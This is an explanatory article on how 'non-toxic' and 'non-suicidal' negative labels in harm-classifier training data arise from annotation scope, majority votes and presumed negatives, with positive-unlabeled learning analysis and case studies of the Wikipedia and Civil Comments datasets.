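# What "non-toxic" and "non-suicidal" labels mean in datasets used to train harm classifiers

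## What a harm classifier learns from, and what its negative labels say

A harm classifier is a program that assigns a text a score or category for one or more kinds of harm, such as insults, hate speech or encouragement of suicide. Most learn from a collection of texts in which people or rules have marked some as harmful (the positive class). The rest (the negative class) are labeled "non-toxic", "non-suicidal", "normal" or simply 0. A positive label usually means that someone found the harm in the text, but a negative label is harder to interpret because it can mean either that someone looked for the harm and didn't find it or that nobody looked.

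Publishers use harm classifiers to hold back abusive comments. Perspective API, a free scoring service launched in 2017 by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and was used in the comment systems of the New York Times and Vox Media (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, *Bye Bye Perspective API*, 2026). Perspective API closes at the end of 2026. Chatbot companies run similar classifiers on users' messages and the model's replies, and language model developers use them to remove flagged text from training data. Text that passes can therefore be published as a comment, shown to a chatbot user, or used to train a new model.

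Four invented texts serve as examples throughout, and only the first is plainly dangerous. The courteous message urges its reader to give up on life, in kind, polite language with no offensive words. The obscene compliment tells a friend, with a swear word, that she looks beautiful. The news report covers a city's suicide prevention programme, and the recipe is for roast chicken.

### From examples to a verdict

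OpenAI describes the usual training method in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). Staff write a policy and then curate thousands of examples of content that the policy allows or forbids. The classifier never receives the policy itself. It has to infer the rule from what the forbidden texts share and how they differ from the allowed ones. (The product that OpenAI was announcing works differently: it takes a written policy along with each text. But OpenAI concedes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still beat it.)

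The negative examples therefore matter as much as the positive ones in setting the decision boundary, the line between what the classifier flags and what it lets pass. If swear words appear only in the positive class, the classifier learns to treat swearing as a reliable sign of harm and will give the obscene compliment a high score. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem in an early version of OpenAI's moderation classifier, which rated the phrase "black women" on its own as hateful with high confidence. The researchers added 69,000 artificial sentences to the training set, made from templates such as "[subject] is selfish", where the subject was either a group of people or an object like a black blanket. The blanket sentences are near-miss negatives, harmless texts that closely resemble harmful ones.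 With both kinds of sentence in the training set, the classifier's average score for detecting hate, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.417 to 0.551.

Good labels are slow to collect, partly because the harms are rare. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in only 0.04% of sampled user prompts. They used the current model's scores to pick out likely cases for annotators, alongside a random sample. Rarity also makes overall agreement with an auditor a poor test of annotators, since someone who marks nearly everything as harmless will agree with the auditor nearly all the time. So for each category the auditors drew ten texts that annotators had marked as undesired and ten that the model rated above 50%. These samples focus the auditors' time on likely harms, but they miss harmful texts that the annotator passed and the model also scored low. Such texts remain in the negative class as hidden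 positives.

When several people judge each text, someone must also decide how to combine their answers. Raters for Civil Comments, a large archive of comments from news sites, chose from four answers: very toxic, toxic, hard to say and not toxic. In the version that Yue (2026) analyses in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, a comment is labelled toxic if at least half of its raters chose one of the two toxic answers, and non-toxic otherwise. Most comments had four raters, so a typical comment is labelled non-toxic if only one rater called it toxic, or if all four chose "hard to say". Language models now do some of this labelling too, and all seven that Yue tested flagged too many comments containing the word "you".

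The classifier gives each new text a score, usually between 0 and 1, and whoever runs it picks a threshold above which a text counts as positive. Google's teaching page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* uses two emails with spam scores of 0.99 and 0.51. A threshold of 0.5 sends both to the spam folder, while 0.95 sends only the first. With Perspective, researchers often use a threshold of 0.7, but Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025), in *Something Just Like TRuST*, found that 0.20 worked best on their data. A comment scoring 0.4 would be non-toxic at a threshold of 0.7 and toxic at 0.20. Hartmann and colleagues point out that a Perspective score does not correspond to how severe a comment is or how many people would object to it.

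A false positive is a harmless text that a classifier flags, and a false negative is a harmful text that it misses. Raising the threshold for flagging generally reduces false positives but increases false negatives. The balance between the two varies widely across systems. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tests moderation models on seven sets of roughly 200 items, with each set about half harmful. Llama-3.1-8B, a small general-purpose language model, flagged 85% of the benign items and missed 8% of the harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B, another small model, flagged 10% of the benign items but missed 54% of the harmful ones.

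All of these error counts assume the labels are correct. If an annotator has marked the courteous message "non-toxic", letting it pass counts as a true negative and flagging it counts as a false positive. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) gives similar examples from real data. Classifiers trained on one safety dataset flagged several texts labelled non-harmful in two other test sets, including a request to see other users' prompts and a request for a love story in which the girl dies. The researchers thought these flags were reasonable, but the flags still lowered the classifiers' scores. The flag on the love story is debatable, but the label on the request for other people's prompts looks more like a gap in what the original annotators had in mind.

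### Three routes into the negative class

The most informative negatives are checked negatives, texts that someone examined for a stated harm and found free of it. How informative they are depends on the annotators' instructions. Atil and colleagues told their annotators to assume nothing about the speaker, the audience or the context, and to choose "non-toxic" whenever a harmless reading was easily available. They acknowledge that some microaggressions will be labelled "non-toxic" as a result, because recognising them takes the information that the annotators lacked. A negative label from this procedure means that the text, taken alone, has an obvious harmless reading, which is less than most people would take "non-toxic" to mean.

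A text can also be negative because nobody examined it for the harm in question. A dataset's label scope is the harms and the part of the exchange that its annotators had to judge. A label carries no information about anything outside that scope. In *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, Zhang, Zhang and Mi (2025) built separate detectors for toxicity, spam and negative sentiment, and a combined detector whose "benign" class means free of all three. A polite advertising scam is therefore negative for the toxicity detector but positive for the combined one. However, the combined detector's examples came from the same three datasets, each annotated for only one of these harms. The annotators of the toxicity data had checked its "benign" examples for toxicity but not for spam.

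Some publishers distinguish "no" from "not examined". In the notes to its released test data, *Evaluation dataset for the paper "A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection"* (2022), OpenAI explains that when a category is missing from a record, "we do not know the label". The scores from the company's current moderation service do not make this distinction. According to OpenAI's *Moderation* guide, an image sent without text receives a score of 0 in the categories that work only on text, such as harassment. A separate field in the output lists the types of input to which each category applied, but a developer who saves only the scores cannot later tell whether a zero means that the category was not checked or that the service found almost no sign of harm.

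Presumed negatives are labelled by source or by rule, without anyone reading them for harm. Markov and colleagues used GPT-3, an earlier language model, to generate twice as many examples as they had human-labelled ones. They labelled some of these positive or negative according to whether the prompt had asked for undesired or safe content. Adding the generated examples made the classifier worse. ToxiGen, a set of 274,000 machine-written statements about minority groups, also takes its labels from the prompts, and Atil and colleagues found those labels particularly noisy when they annotated some of the texts again. Under the guidelines in *The methodology of Constructing the Large-Scale Dataset* (2026), which covers suicidal signals in Russian social media, annotators mark any message in a foreign language as unrelated to suicide, so the courteous message, written in English, would be labelled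 negative.

Labels can also come from a model's scores, and they then depend on the model's version. Hartmann and colleagues describe how researchers rescored the unchanged prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used collection of text snippets, with a later version of Perspective. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 moved the other way.

Presumed negatives can still be useful. A thousand posts from a cooking forum will contain very few suicidal ones, and paying people to read them all would be a poor use of a small budget. The labels become a problem when a later user of the dataset assumes that someone checked the posts.

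### Four texts under three labels

Labels in this field commonly record an annotator's answer to one of three different questions. A toxicity label describes a text's wording and likely reception. An author-risk label records whether the writer seems to be in danger of suicide. A reader-harm label records whether the text encourages a reader to self-harm. The unit of annotation, which is what the annotator judges, is therefore the author for author-risk labels and the post for the other two.

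| Text | Toxicity label | Author-risk label | Reader-harm label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courteous message | Probably non-toxic | No risk shown | Harmful |
| Obscene compliment | Disputed | No risk shown | Not harmful |
| News report on prevention | Non-toxic | No risk shown | Not harmful, if it depicts no act |
| Recipe | Non-toxic | No risk shown | Not harmful |

The top row includes "probably" because Jigsaw's public definition of a toxic comment differs slightly from the instructions given to annotators. The public definition requires a comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues found that the instructions required only one of these conditions. An annotator who found nothing rude, disrespectful or unreasonable in the courteous message would have to label it non-toxic under the public definition, however distressing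 its effect, but could label it toxic under the instructions for its effect alone. If only one of four annotators did so, the message would still be in the negative class.

Author-risk schemes also give the courteous message a negative label, but they do so because they rate the writer's own risk. In *RSD-15K* (2025), a dataset of social media posts, the class for posts that show no suicidal risk includes those about other people's suicidal thoughts or behaviour. *Beyond the Flag* (2026) uses a four-level scheme written by a clinician. The lowest level includes supportive words to others and shared resources, and the levels above it all concern distress, suicidal thoughts or acts. A note that urges someone else to die, from a writer who shows no distress, therefore fits only the lowest level, along with notes that try to comfort. This is not an error by the clinician, because the label stands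 in for an assessment of the writer and is, in the paper's words, "not a description of the text".

Only the question about harm to the reader identifies the message as harmful. OpenAI's moderation service separates the two questions, with one category for a speaker who expresses an intention to self-harm and another for content that encourages or instructs others to do so. The second seems harder to detect. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports a score of 0.826 out of 1 for detecting intent and 0.673 for encouragement and instructions, the second lowest of thirteen categories. Such scores also fall when a category is rarer in the test data, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap.

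An annotator could defend labeling the obscene compliment either toxic or non-toxic. Atil and colleagues give a near-identical sentence as an example of swearing that may not be toxic, yet their guidelines also list profanity as a form of abusive language. The news report is easier for a person to label but difficult for a program, because it shares much of its vocabulary with texts by people in crisis. OpenAI's general self-harm category also covers content that "depicts" self-harm, so a classifier might flag a report that described a death but would not flag one about a telephone line. Someone who downloads only the toxicity column could not tell the courteous message from the recipe.

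### What positive evidence of safety requires

*Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025) states that a single contributing factor is enough to make a text toxic, whereas a non-toxic text must be free of all such factors. One swear word or threat can therefore justify a "toxic" label, but justifying a "non-toxic" label requires a list of possible factors and a check of the text against each one.

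The recipe is correctly labeled negative in all three columns, but it can still make a family ill if its instructions leave the chicken half raw. Food safety was not on any annotator's list. Whether that omission matters depends on how the labels are used. A newspaper screening comments for abuse can ignore it, but a company training a cooking assistant cannot. Markov and colleagues make a similar point about the sentence "I will kill you", which their scheme counts as violence but which may be unobjectionable in a novel.

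Calling a text safe, then, requires a stated list of harms, a stated use, and a record that someone or something checked the text against that list with that use in mind. A missing harm label provides none of these by itself. Some annotation schemes provide part of this information. The one that Markov and colleagues used has named subcategories for acceptable material, such as sex education or a hateful remark quoted in order to comment on it. An annotator who uses one of these records what the text is and why it was acceptable. Their self-harm category has no such subcategory, so annotators could only record the news report on prevention as "not self-harm", the same as the recipe. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) describes a more thorough scheme, drawn from 204 provisions in public safety standards, in which the specification for each label sets out both the behaviour it permits and the behaviour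 that violates it.

For many jobs, a negative label only needs to rule out one kind of harm. If a moderator just wants to know whether a comment is abusive, a non-abusive label from annotators who checked for abuse is a good answer, provided they saw enough of the conversation to judge.

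## What a negative label can prove: logic and probability

Calling a comment safe claims more than calling it non-abusive. If the list of harms has k entries, "safe" means not harm 1, not harm 2, and so on through harm k. This is a conjunction, which is true only if every part is true. A "non-toxic" label establishes at most one part and does not establish the other k − 1.

How much the open parts matter depends on how common the other harms are and how much they overlap. Suppose a list has 15 harms and each occurs in 1% of texts. If the harms always occur together, 1% of texts are harmful. If they never do, 15% are, and if they occur independently, about 14% are. Real harms often overlap. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Model*, had ten annotators mark every one of 15 categories that applied to each of 15,063 texts. Majority votes produced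 24,034 positive labels, about 1.6 per text. For example, a prompt from someone who hates a neighbour and wants to harm him without getting caught falls under violence, physical harm and deception. Because of this overlap, learning that a comment is not toxic makes it somewhat less likely to be a threat. It is much weaker evidence against a scam, since scammers have good reason to be polite.

In the same dataset, a category that annotators were not asked to judge can be recorded as a false negative. To save money, the annotators of its 88,762 training texts picked only the most salient category for each one. The other 14 entries became zeros, which Kou and colleagues treat as unobserved instead of negative. If the 15,063 fully annotated texts had been labelled this way, each would have kept at most one positive label, and at least 8,971 of their 24,034 positive labels (37%) would have become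 zeros. Treating those zeros as negatives would train a classifier to label the prompt about the neighbour as involving no deception.

### What ends up in the negative class

Comments labeled "non-toxic" can include both toxic comments that annotators missed and comments with other harms that annotators weren't asked about. In a hypothetical example, a news site collects 100,000 comments, of which 10,000 are toxic. Its annotators miss 20% of the toxic comments and never label a non-toxic one as toxic. Of the 90,000 comments that really are non-toxic, 1% contain some other harm, such as a scam or dangerous medical advice.

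The annotators put 8,000 comments in the positive class and 92,000 in the negative class. The negative class includes the 2,000 toxic comments they missed and 900 comments with another kind of harm, so 2,900 of its comments, or about 3.2%, are harmful.

These annotators got 98% of their labels right, which is good by ordinary standards. Their negative label lowers the chance that a comment is toxic from 10% to 2.2%, but the chance that it contains the other harm stays at about 1%.

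| Toxic comments in 100,000 | Share missed | Toxic comments left in the negative class | Comments with another harm | Size of negative class | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20% | 2,000 | 900 | 92,000 | 3.2% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 5,000 | 900 | 95,000 | 6.2% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0 | 900 | 90,000 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 200 | 990 | 99,200 | 1.2% |

Better annotators would help a lot in the top two rows but little in the bottom row, where the target harm is rare and 990 of the 1,190 harmful texts are harmful in ways the annotators' question didn't cover.

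### Learning from positives and leftovers

Missed toxic comments are an instance of a problem studied in positive-unlabeled learning, where the training data are known positives plus unlabelled examples that may be either positive or negative. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, give medical records as an example. A record lists the diseases that a doctor has diagnosed, so it does not distinguish a patient with undiagnosed diabetes from a patient without diabetes. They call it the "most naive" assumption to treat all unlabelled examples as negative, but add that people often do so because it lets them use standard training methods.

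Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, worked out what this does to a classifier's scores. Let c be the fraction of true positives that receive a positive label, which is 0.8 for the news site. They assume that no harmless text receives a positive label and that every harmful text has the same chance c of receiving one, whatever its wording. For a text to carry a positive label, then, it has to be harmful and someone has to have labelled it, so for any text:

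chance of a positive label = c × chance of being harmful

A classifier trained to separate the labelled texts from the rest estimates the left-hand side. Its scores are therefore too low by the same factor for every text.

If c is 0.8, a comment that is certainly toxic scores 0.8. A threshold of 0.5 then flags only comments whose true probability of being toxic is at least 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625, so a comment with a 60% chance of being toxic isn't flagged. If c is 0.4, no score exceeds 0.4 and the classifier flags nothing, even if it ranks comments correctly from least to most likely to be toxic.

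If c is known, the simple fix is to divide every score by c or lower the threshold from 0.5 to 0.5c. Neither changes the order of the texts, so a moderator who reads the hundred highest-scoring comments each day would see the same hundred with or without the correction.

Elkan and Noto also derive how a missing label changes the probability that a single text is harmful. If the probability is p based on the wording alone, it falls to (1 − c)p ÷ (1 − cp) when annotators don't flag the text, where c is the share of harmful texts they usually flag. A comment with a 50% chance of being toxic drops to 17% when c is 0.8, but only to 37.5% when c is 0.4. The negative label is evidence in both cases, but it is stronger when annotators catch more of the harmful texts.

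Elkan and Noto estimate c by averaging the classifier's scores over labelled positives held back from training. They tested this on protein records, using 2,453 entries from a specialist database as positives and 4,906 from a general one as unlabelled examples. Earlier manual work had identified 348 of the unlabelled records as positives, so the true value of c was known to be 0.876. Every estimate came within 0.15% of it.

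This method is less certain to work for comments. The proof behind the estimate assumes that every labelled positive has a probability of 1 of being positive. That is reasonable for proteins, which either do a certain job in the cell or don't, but toxicity has many more borderline cases. If c were really 0.8 and the comments labelled toxic had an average true probability of 0.8 of being toxic, the method would estimate c as 0.64, and the corrected scores would be too high.

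### When annotators miss polite harm more often

The assumption that annotators miss positives at random is the weakest part of the argument. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) point out in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* that patients are diagnosed only if they visit a doctor, which depends partly on how severe their symptoms are and on their social position. They replace the constant c with a propensity score, e(x), which is the chance that a positive example with attributes x is labeled positive.

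Suppose 8,000 of the site's 10,000 toxic comments are openly abusive and 2,000 are polite. The annotators catch 95% of the abusive ones (7,600) and 20% of the polite ones (400). They still label 8,000 comments as toxic, c is still 0.8 overall, and the negative class still has 92,000 comments, 2,000 of them toxic. However, 1,600 of those 2,000 are now polite. Someone who downloaded the dataset would find the same totals as before.

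Dividing by c no longer corrects the scores. A polite comment that is certainly toxic scores 0.20, which the correction raises only to 0.25, so it still passes as non-toxic. An openly abusive comment scores 0.95, which becomes 1.19, an impossible probability. The ranking is also wrong, because a rude comment with only an even chance of being toxic scores 0.475, more than twice the polite comment's score.

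Estimating c from the labelled comments makes things worse, because few of them are polite. Their average score is 0.91, which would imply that the collection contains about 8,770 toxic comments and that the annotators missed about 770 of them, when they actually missed 2,000.

A negative label is also much weaker evidence of harmlessness when the text is polite. If a message's wording alone makes it 90% likely to be harmful, a negative label lowers that probability to 31% when annotators catch 95% of harmful messages like it, but only to 88% when they catch 20%. Polite messages are likely to fall into the second case when annotators look mainly for rudeness.

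Han and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Fortifying Toxic Speech Detectors Against Veiled Toxicity*, tested how a classifier performs when veiled offences are labelled non-toxic in its training data. From social media posts that annotators had judged offensive to some group, they selected those that Perspective scored lowest, on average no higher than ordinary Reddit posts. They put 2,000 of these veiled offences in the non-toxic class with 8,000 harmless posts, and used 2,000 openly offensive posts as the positive class. The resulting classifier caught 97.2% of open offences in the test data but only 1.2% of veiled ones. When they retrained it with the veiled offences correctly labelled, it caught 76.0% of them, while the share of harmless posts it let through fell from 99.6% to 94.8%. The experiment was designed as an extreme case, with every veiled offence in the original training set mislabelled,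 and it didn't measure how often human annotators miss such offences.

There is some evidence that annotators' beliefs affect which harms they miss. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their own beliefs. The higher people scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less offensive they found the anti-Black posts, with a correlation of −0.51. A second study, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, found a weaker association in the same direction. In the first study, both White and Black participants gave the anti-Black posts high average ratings (3.59 and 3.85 out of 5), so the results don't show that most annotators overlook this kind of harm. But if a project's annotators all tend to overlook the same kind of harm, the project will miss that kind more than others, and adding similar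 annotators won't fix the problem. Sap and colleagues also found that more conservative annotators were more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. When those posts are harmless, such ratings violate the other assumption in Elkan and Noto's derivation, that harmless texts never receive a positive label.

### Why the share of hidden positives cannot be read off the data

If the propensity scores were known, we could correct for systematic misses. Bekker and colleagues count each labelled example as 1/e(x) examples. The 400 polite comments that the annotators caught would count as 400 ÷ 0.20 = 2,000, and the 7,600 abusive ones as 7,600 ÷ 0.95 = 8,000, which recovers the true total of 10,000.

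Learning e(x) from the same data is difficult. *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* (2026), a paper on patient records, explains that the probability of being positive and the propensity appear only as a product. Suppose that 20% of a certain kind of polite comment carries a toxic label. All such comments might be toxic, with annotators catching one in five, or only one in five might be toxic, with annotators catching them all. Both cases produce the same 20% rate, so collecting more comments would not distinguish them.

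One way to break the tie is to assume, as Bekker and colleagues do, that the propensity depends on fewer attributes than the harm does. If annotators' success depended only on whether a comment was in English or Spanish, a researcher could estimate one c for each language. But their success probably depended on wording too, because annotators recognise harm through the same words that make a text harmful. It may also have depended on something the dataset never recorded, for instance if annotators read the whole thread but the published file contains only the comment. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) describes modelling as impossible in that situation unless the missing variables become available.

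Even if the misses are random, the share of hidden positives is not identifiable, meaning that more than one value fits the data equally well. *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) sets out the algebra. For example, the news site's 92,000 negatives could be 90,000 non-toxic comments and 2,000 toxic ones that the annotators missed, or they could all be non-toxic, with 2,000 that happen to read just like toxic comments. If the labelled positives are representative, the data can still give an upper limit on the hidden share, which is the share of the pool that resembles those positives.

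The usual solution is to assume irreducibility, which means that the negative class does not contain a portion with the same mix of texts as the positive class. Under this assumption, the ceiling equals the true share. The assumption is plausible for comments if at least one kind of toxic comment has no harmless lookalike. That is not obvious, because obscene compliments, quoted insults and dialogue from novels can all resemble toxic comments. Even if the assumption holds, the estimate may not be usable. According to *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (2021), estimates can in the worst case approach the true share arbitrarily slowly as the data grow.

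Learning becomes even harder when the harm itself changes, as when spammers adapt to a filter. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2020), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift*, show that it is still possible even if the old positives look nothing like the new ones. But their method needs unlabelled data from both periods, a known share of positives in each, and a negative class that has stayed the same. If both classes change arbitrarily, learning is impossible without more data or further assumptions.

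Hidden positives distort test results too. Suppose a classifier flags all 10,000 toxic comments on the news site and nothing else. Measured against the labels, 2,000 of its flags are false positives, and its precision, the share of its flags that match a toxic label, is 80%. A classifier that copied all the annotators' mistakes would have a precision of 100%. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* gives a correction for such figures, but it requires the proportion of positives among the unlabelled examples, which the data do not show.

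### What a clean sample buys

Reading some of the negative class is a more direct way to find out. If a fraction p of it is harmful, the chance that n random texts are all harmless is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), a formula that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives for side effects in small medical trials. For n above about 30, this is close to 3/n. A reader who finds nothing harmful in 300 random texts can say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the class is harmful. With 3,000 harmless texts, the limit is 0.1%, which for the news site would still allow 92 harmful comments.

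A small random sample can easily miss the harmful comments in a negative class. With 3.2% of the class harmful, a sample of 50 comments would contain no harmful ones about one time in five, and a sample of 100 about one time in 25. A sample of 300 would contain nine or ten on average and would almost certainly include at least one.

The calculation is valid only if the reader recognises every harm they see. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises them to ask how thorough the search was whenever a trial reports no adverse events. If a reader notices only one in five polite harms and finds none in 300 texts, the upper limit on the rate of such harms is 3 ÷ (300 × 0.2), or 5%. For this reason, having the original annotators recheck the same comments is a poor test of their work.

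A bigger sample does not help if the harm is never recorded. *Missing data as data* (Basiri and Brunsdon, 2022) gives the example of burglary counts compiled from insurance claims. Households that cannot afford insurance appear to have had no burglaries. These homes often have no alarm either, so someone using the counts to study burglar alarms might underestimate their benefit. The same problem would arise if a platform treated every comment without a user complaint as harmless.

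The limit also covers only the harms that the reader looked for. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* makes a similar point about medicines: the absence of one side effect in a trial does not show that the drug has no side effects. If one team checks 300 random texts for all 15 harms on a list and finds none, at most about 1% of the class has any of them. If 15 teams each check a separate sample of 300 for a single harm and find none, each gets a limit of about 1%, but the limits add up to about 15%, and the chance that all 15 hold at once may be well below 95%. Since a text is "safe" only if it has none of the harms, it is better to check the same texts for everything on the list.

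If a random sample contains no harmful texts, we can estimate an upper limit on the likely harmful share of the whole collection, but we can't conclude that any particular text outside the sample is harmless. The upper limit is often enough. For example, reading 300 random posts from a cooking forum would take an afternoon or two, and would let researchers estimate the largest likely number of suicidal posts among thousands of presumed negatives.

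### Where a negative label is the right training signal

A fair objection to much of this is that nobody asked the news site's annotators about scams, and a toxicity classifier isn't meant to detect them. For that classifier, the 900 comments with other harms are correct negatives, and moving them into the positive class would teach it to flag polite sales talk. The only relevant errors are the 2,000 missed toxic comments, which make up 2.2% of the negative class. If the annotators missed them at random, these errors lower every score by a fifth, which can be corrected by lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4.

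This defence is sound but limited, and it has experimental support. In Elkan and Noto's protein experiment, the best classifier was trained on complete labels, with all 348 hidden positives moved to the positive class. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of positives found, was 0.947 out of 1. Their own methods, which used no negative labels, scored 0.931 and 0.942. Real negative labels improved the score, though by a narrow margin, in a set where only 7% of the unlabelled records were hidden positives.

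One could also read Han and Tsvetkov's results as support for negative labels. Although one in five texts in their original non-toxic class was offensive, the classifier caught 97.2% of open offences and let 99.6% of harmless posts through. An operator who only wants to block open abuse could use the classifier as it is.

The defence holds only if annotators checked the texts for the same harm that the classifier is supposed to detect. Even then, it does not cover harm that annotators systematically miss. If a classifier is meant to find messages that encourage self-harm, the courteous message is one of them, and a negative label on it is wrong.

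It also depends on whether anyone recorded the examination. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) observes that doctors test both ill and healthy patients but may store only the positive results. A patient who tested negative then has the same file as one who never took the test. Similarly, if a dataset publisher keeps the positive marks and fills every other cell with a zero, an item that annotators judged negative looks the same as one they never judged.

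## How toxicity and chatbot datasets fill their negative class

Researchers often train toxicity classifiers on two public collections of comments that Jigsaw helped build, one from Wikipedia and one from news sites. More recent datasets cover chatbot conversations, where annotators can judge the user's prompt, the chatbot's reply, or both together. Whoever builds either kind of dataset has to decide what to ask annotators, how many annotators to use, and how to settle split votes. Any text that isn't labeled positive under these rules goes into the negative class, so "non-toxic" means something slightly different in each dataset.

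### Wikipedia comments

In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) asked crowdworkers, "Does the comment contain a personal attack or harassment?" Workers could answer that there was no attack, or that there was an attack aimed at the recipient, aimed at a third party, reported or quoted from elsewhere, or of some other kind. The study did not use the distinctions among the four kinds of attack, so a comment that quotes an insult to complain about it seems to get the same label as the original insult.

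The researchers tried several wordings of the question on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement. Choosing the wording this way makes the labels more consistent, but people agree most easily about open insults such as "you suck", which was included as an example in the question. An annotator reading the courteous message could reasonably have chosen either "another kind of attack" or "no attack".

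Only 0.9% of 37,611 comments drawn at random from Wikipedia's discussion pages were attacks. To get enough positive examples, the researchers added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taking five from around each block. Of these, 16.9% were attacks. By these figures, nearly two thirds of the roughly 102,000 comments in the negative class come from the blocked users. The harmless comments in this group make good near-miss negatives because many come from heated arguments, but the group is also more likely than a random sample to include veiled attacks.

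At least ten people judged each comment, and a comment counts as an attack if a majority said so. Wulczyn and colleagues removed annotators who got fewer than 70% of a set of test questions right. Agreement among the rest was 0.45, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Annotators disagreed on most comments, and only 11.7% of comments are attacks by majority vote, so at least 43% of the negative ones must have had one or more annotators who saw an attack. The majority rule gives a comment the same negative label whether one annotator in ten saw an attack, which may only reflect a careless click, or four did, which is harder to dismiss.

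The discarded votes carry useful information. Wulczyn and colleagues trained each of their classifiers twice, once on the majority verdict and once on the fraction of annotators who saw an attack. Training on the fractions gave better results every time, even at predicting the majority verdict. For the best classifier, the chance of ranking a random attack above a random non-attack rose from 95.9% to 96.6%, and the correlation between its scores and those fractions rose from 0.59 to 0.68.

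The same comments are also labeled for toxicity and aggression, according to *Extractive Adversarial Networks* (2018). Another set of Wikipedia comments, released through the competition site Kaggle, has six labels: toxic, severely toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate. *Generalisation of Cyberbullying Detection* (2020) puts a comment from this set in its positive class if any of the six applies. Its negative class is narrower than "not a personal attack" because it also excludes obscenity aimed at nobody. The paper notes that the data came without a description of how it was annotated, so a researcher who relied on the competition files alone could not tell how many people had read a comment before it was marked as having none of the six labels.

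### News comments and the cut at one half

In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) apply Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity to Civil Comments, so a comment is toxic only if it would drive people out of a discussion. Raters would have little reason to call a friendly comment that recommends a worthless cancer cure toxic, since it might keep everyone talking.

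For each comment, Jigsaw released the fraction of raters who called it toxic. The cut at one half is a later step. Yue uses it, as do *Toxic Conversation*, a copy of the data on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face, and *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (2020), which calls the class below the cut "non-toxic".

If four of ten raters call a comment toxic, its score is 0.4, one vote short of a toxic label, so it gets the same "non-toxic" label as a comment that nobody objected to. If only four of those ten raters, chosen at random, had seen the comment, it would have had a 55% chance of being labelled toxic, because two votes out of four are enough. In Yue's study, 66% of comments had exactly four raters, so identical comments can easily end up in different classes depending on how many people rated them.

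Tied ratings cause further confusion. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (Duchêne, Jamet and colleagues, 2023) describes a comment as toxic if its score is greater than 0.5, which would make every two-two split non-toxic. But the paper reports that 7.99% of comments are toxic (159,782 of 1,999,516), and a rule of "0.5 or more" also gives about 8%. Most comments have four raters, so two-two splits can hardly be rare enough for both rules to give the same share. The ties were probably labelled toxic.

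Borkan and colleagues report that 8.00% of 1,804,875 comments are toxic, but not how many of the others scored between 0 and 0.5. Yue's data allow a rough estimate. Among comments that the other raters mostly considered non-toxic, a single rater says "toxic" about 6% of the time if the comment doesn't contain the word "you", and up to 10% if it contains it several times. If each comment had four raters and the rate were 6%, between a fifth and a quarter of the negative class, or 330,000 to 415,000 comments, would have at least one toxic vote. The true number would be lower if toxic votes cluster on the same comments, and higher if many comments have more than four raters.

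More comments can fall between toxic and non-toxic when raters have more options. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), five people rated each comment on a scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". Only 1% of comments had a median rating of "extremely toxic", while 39.1% were rated slightly or moderately toxic. The writer of one comment in this middle group predicted that "kids with hoodies" would be future criminals. With a yes-or-no label, raters would have to mark every comment in the group as either toxic or non-toxic.

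Some researchers define "non-toxic" more strictly. Yue calls a comment clearly non-toxic only if fewer than 20% of its raters objected. *Simple Text Detoxification by Identifying a Linear Toxic Subspace in Language Model Embeddings* (2021) takes its non-toxic examples only from comments with a score of exactly 0 and its toxic ones only from those above 0.75. This removes most of the disputed comments, though a score of 0 can still include raters who answered "hard to say". It also means the classifier isn't trained on the comments people disagree about, which are probably the ones moderators need the most help with.

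A labelled copy on Hugging Face shows the kinds of comments that the usual cutoff leaves in the non-toxic class. Comments marked "not toxic" include one that calls a named person a bore and another that accuses a sports union of not minding when its members beat their wives. A joke about a politician's stupidity is marked "toxic". One rater in four may have objected to the first two comments, or none may have, and the final labels alone don't show which.

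Raters also judged each comment without seeing the one it answered, according to the data card from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. The card also lists a separate set of 9,969 comments for which raters did see the previous comment. Yue measured how much more often a reply is toxic when the comment before it is toxic. The ratio was 2.48 when raters saw only the reply and 3.36 when they also saw the previous comment. Context therefore changes some of the labels, and a "non-toxic" label in the main dataset is based only on the comment read by itself.

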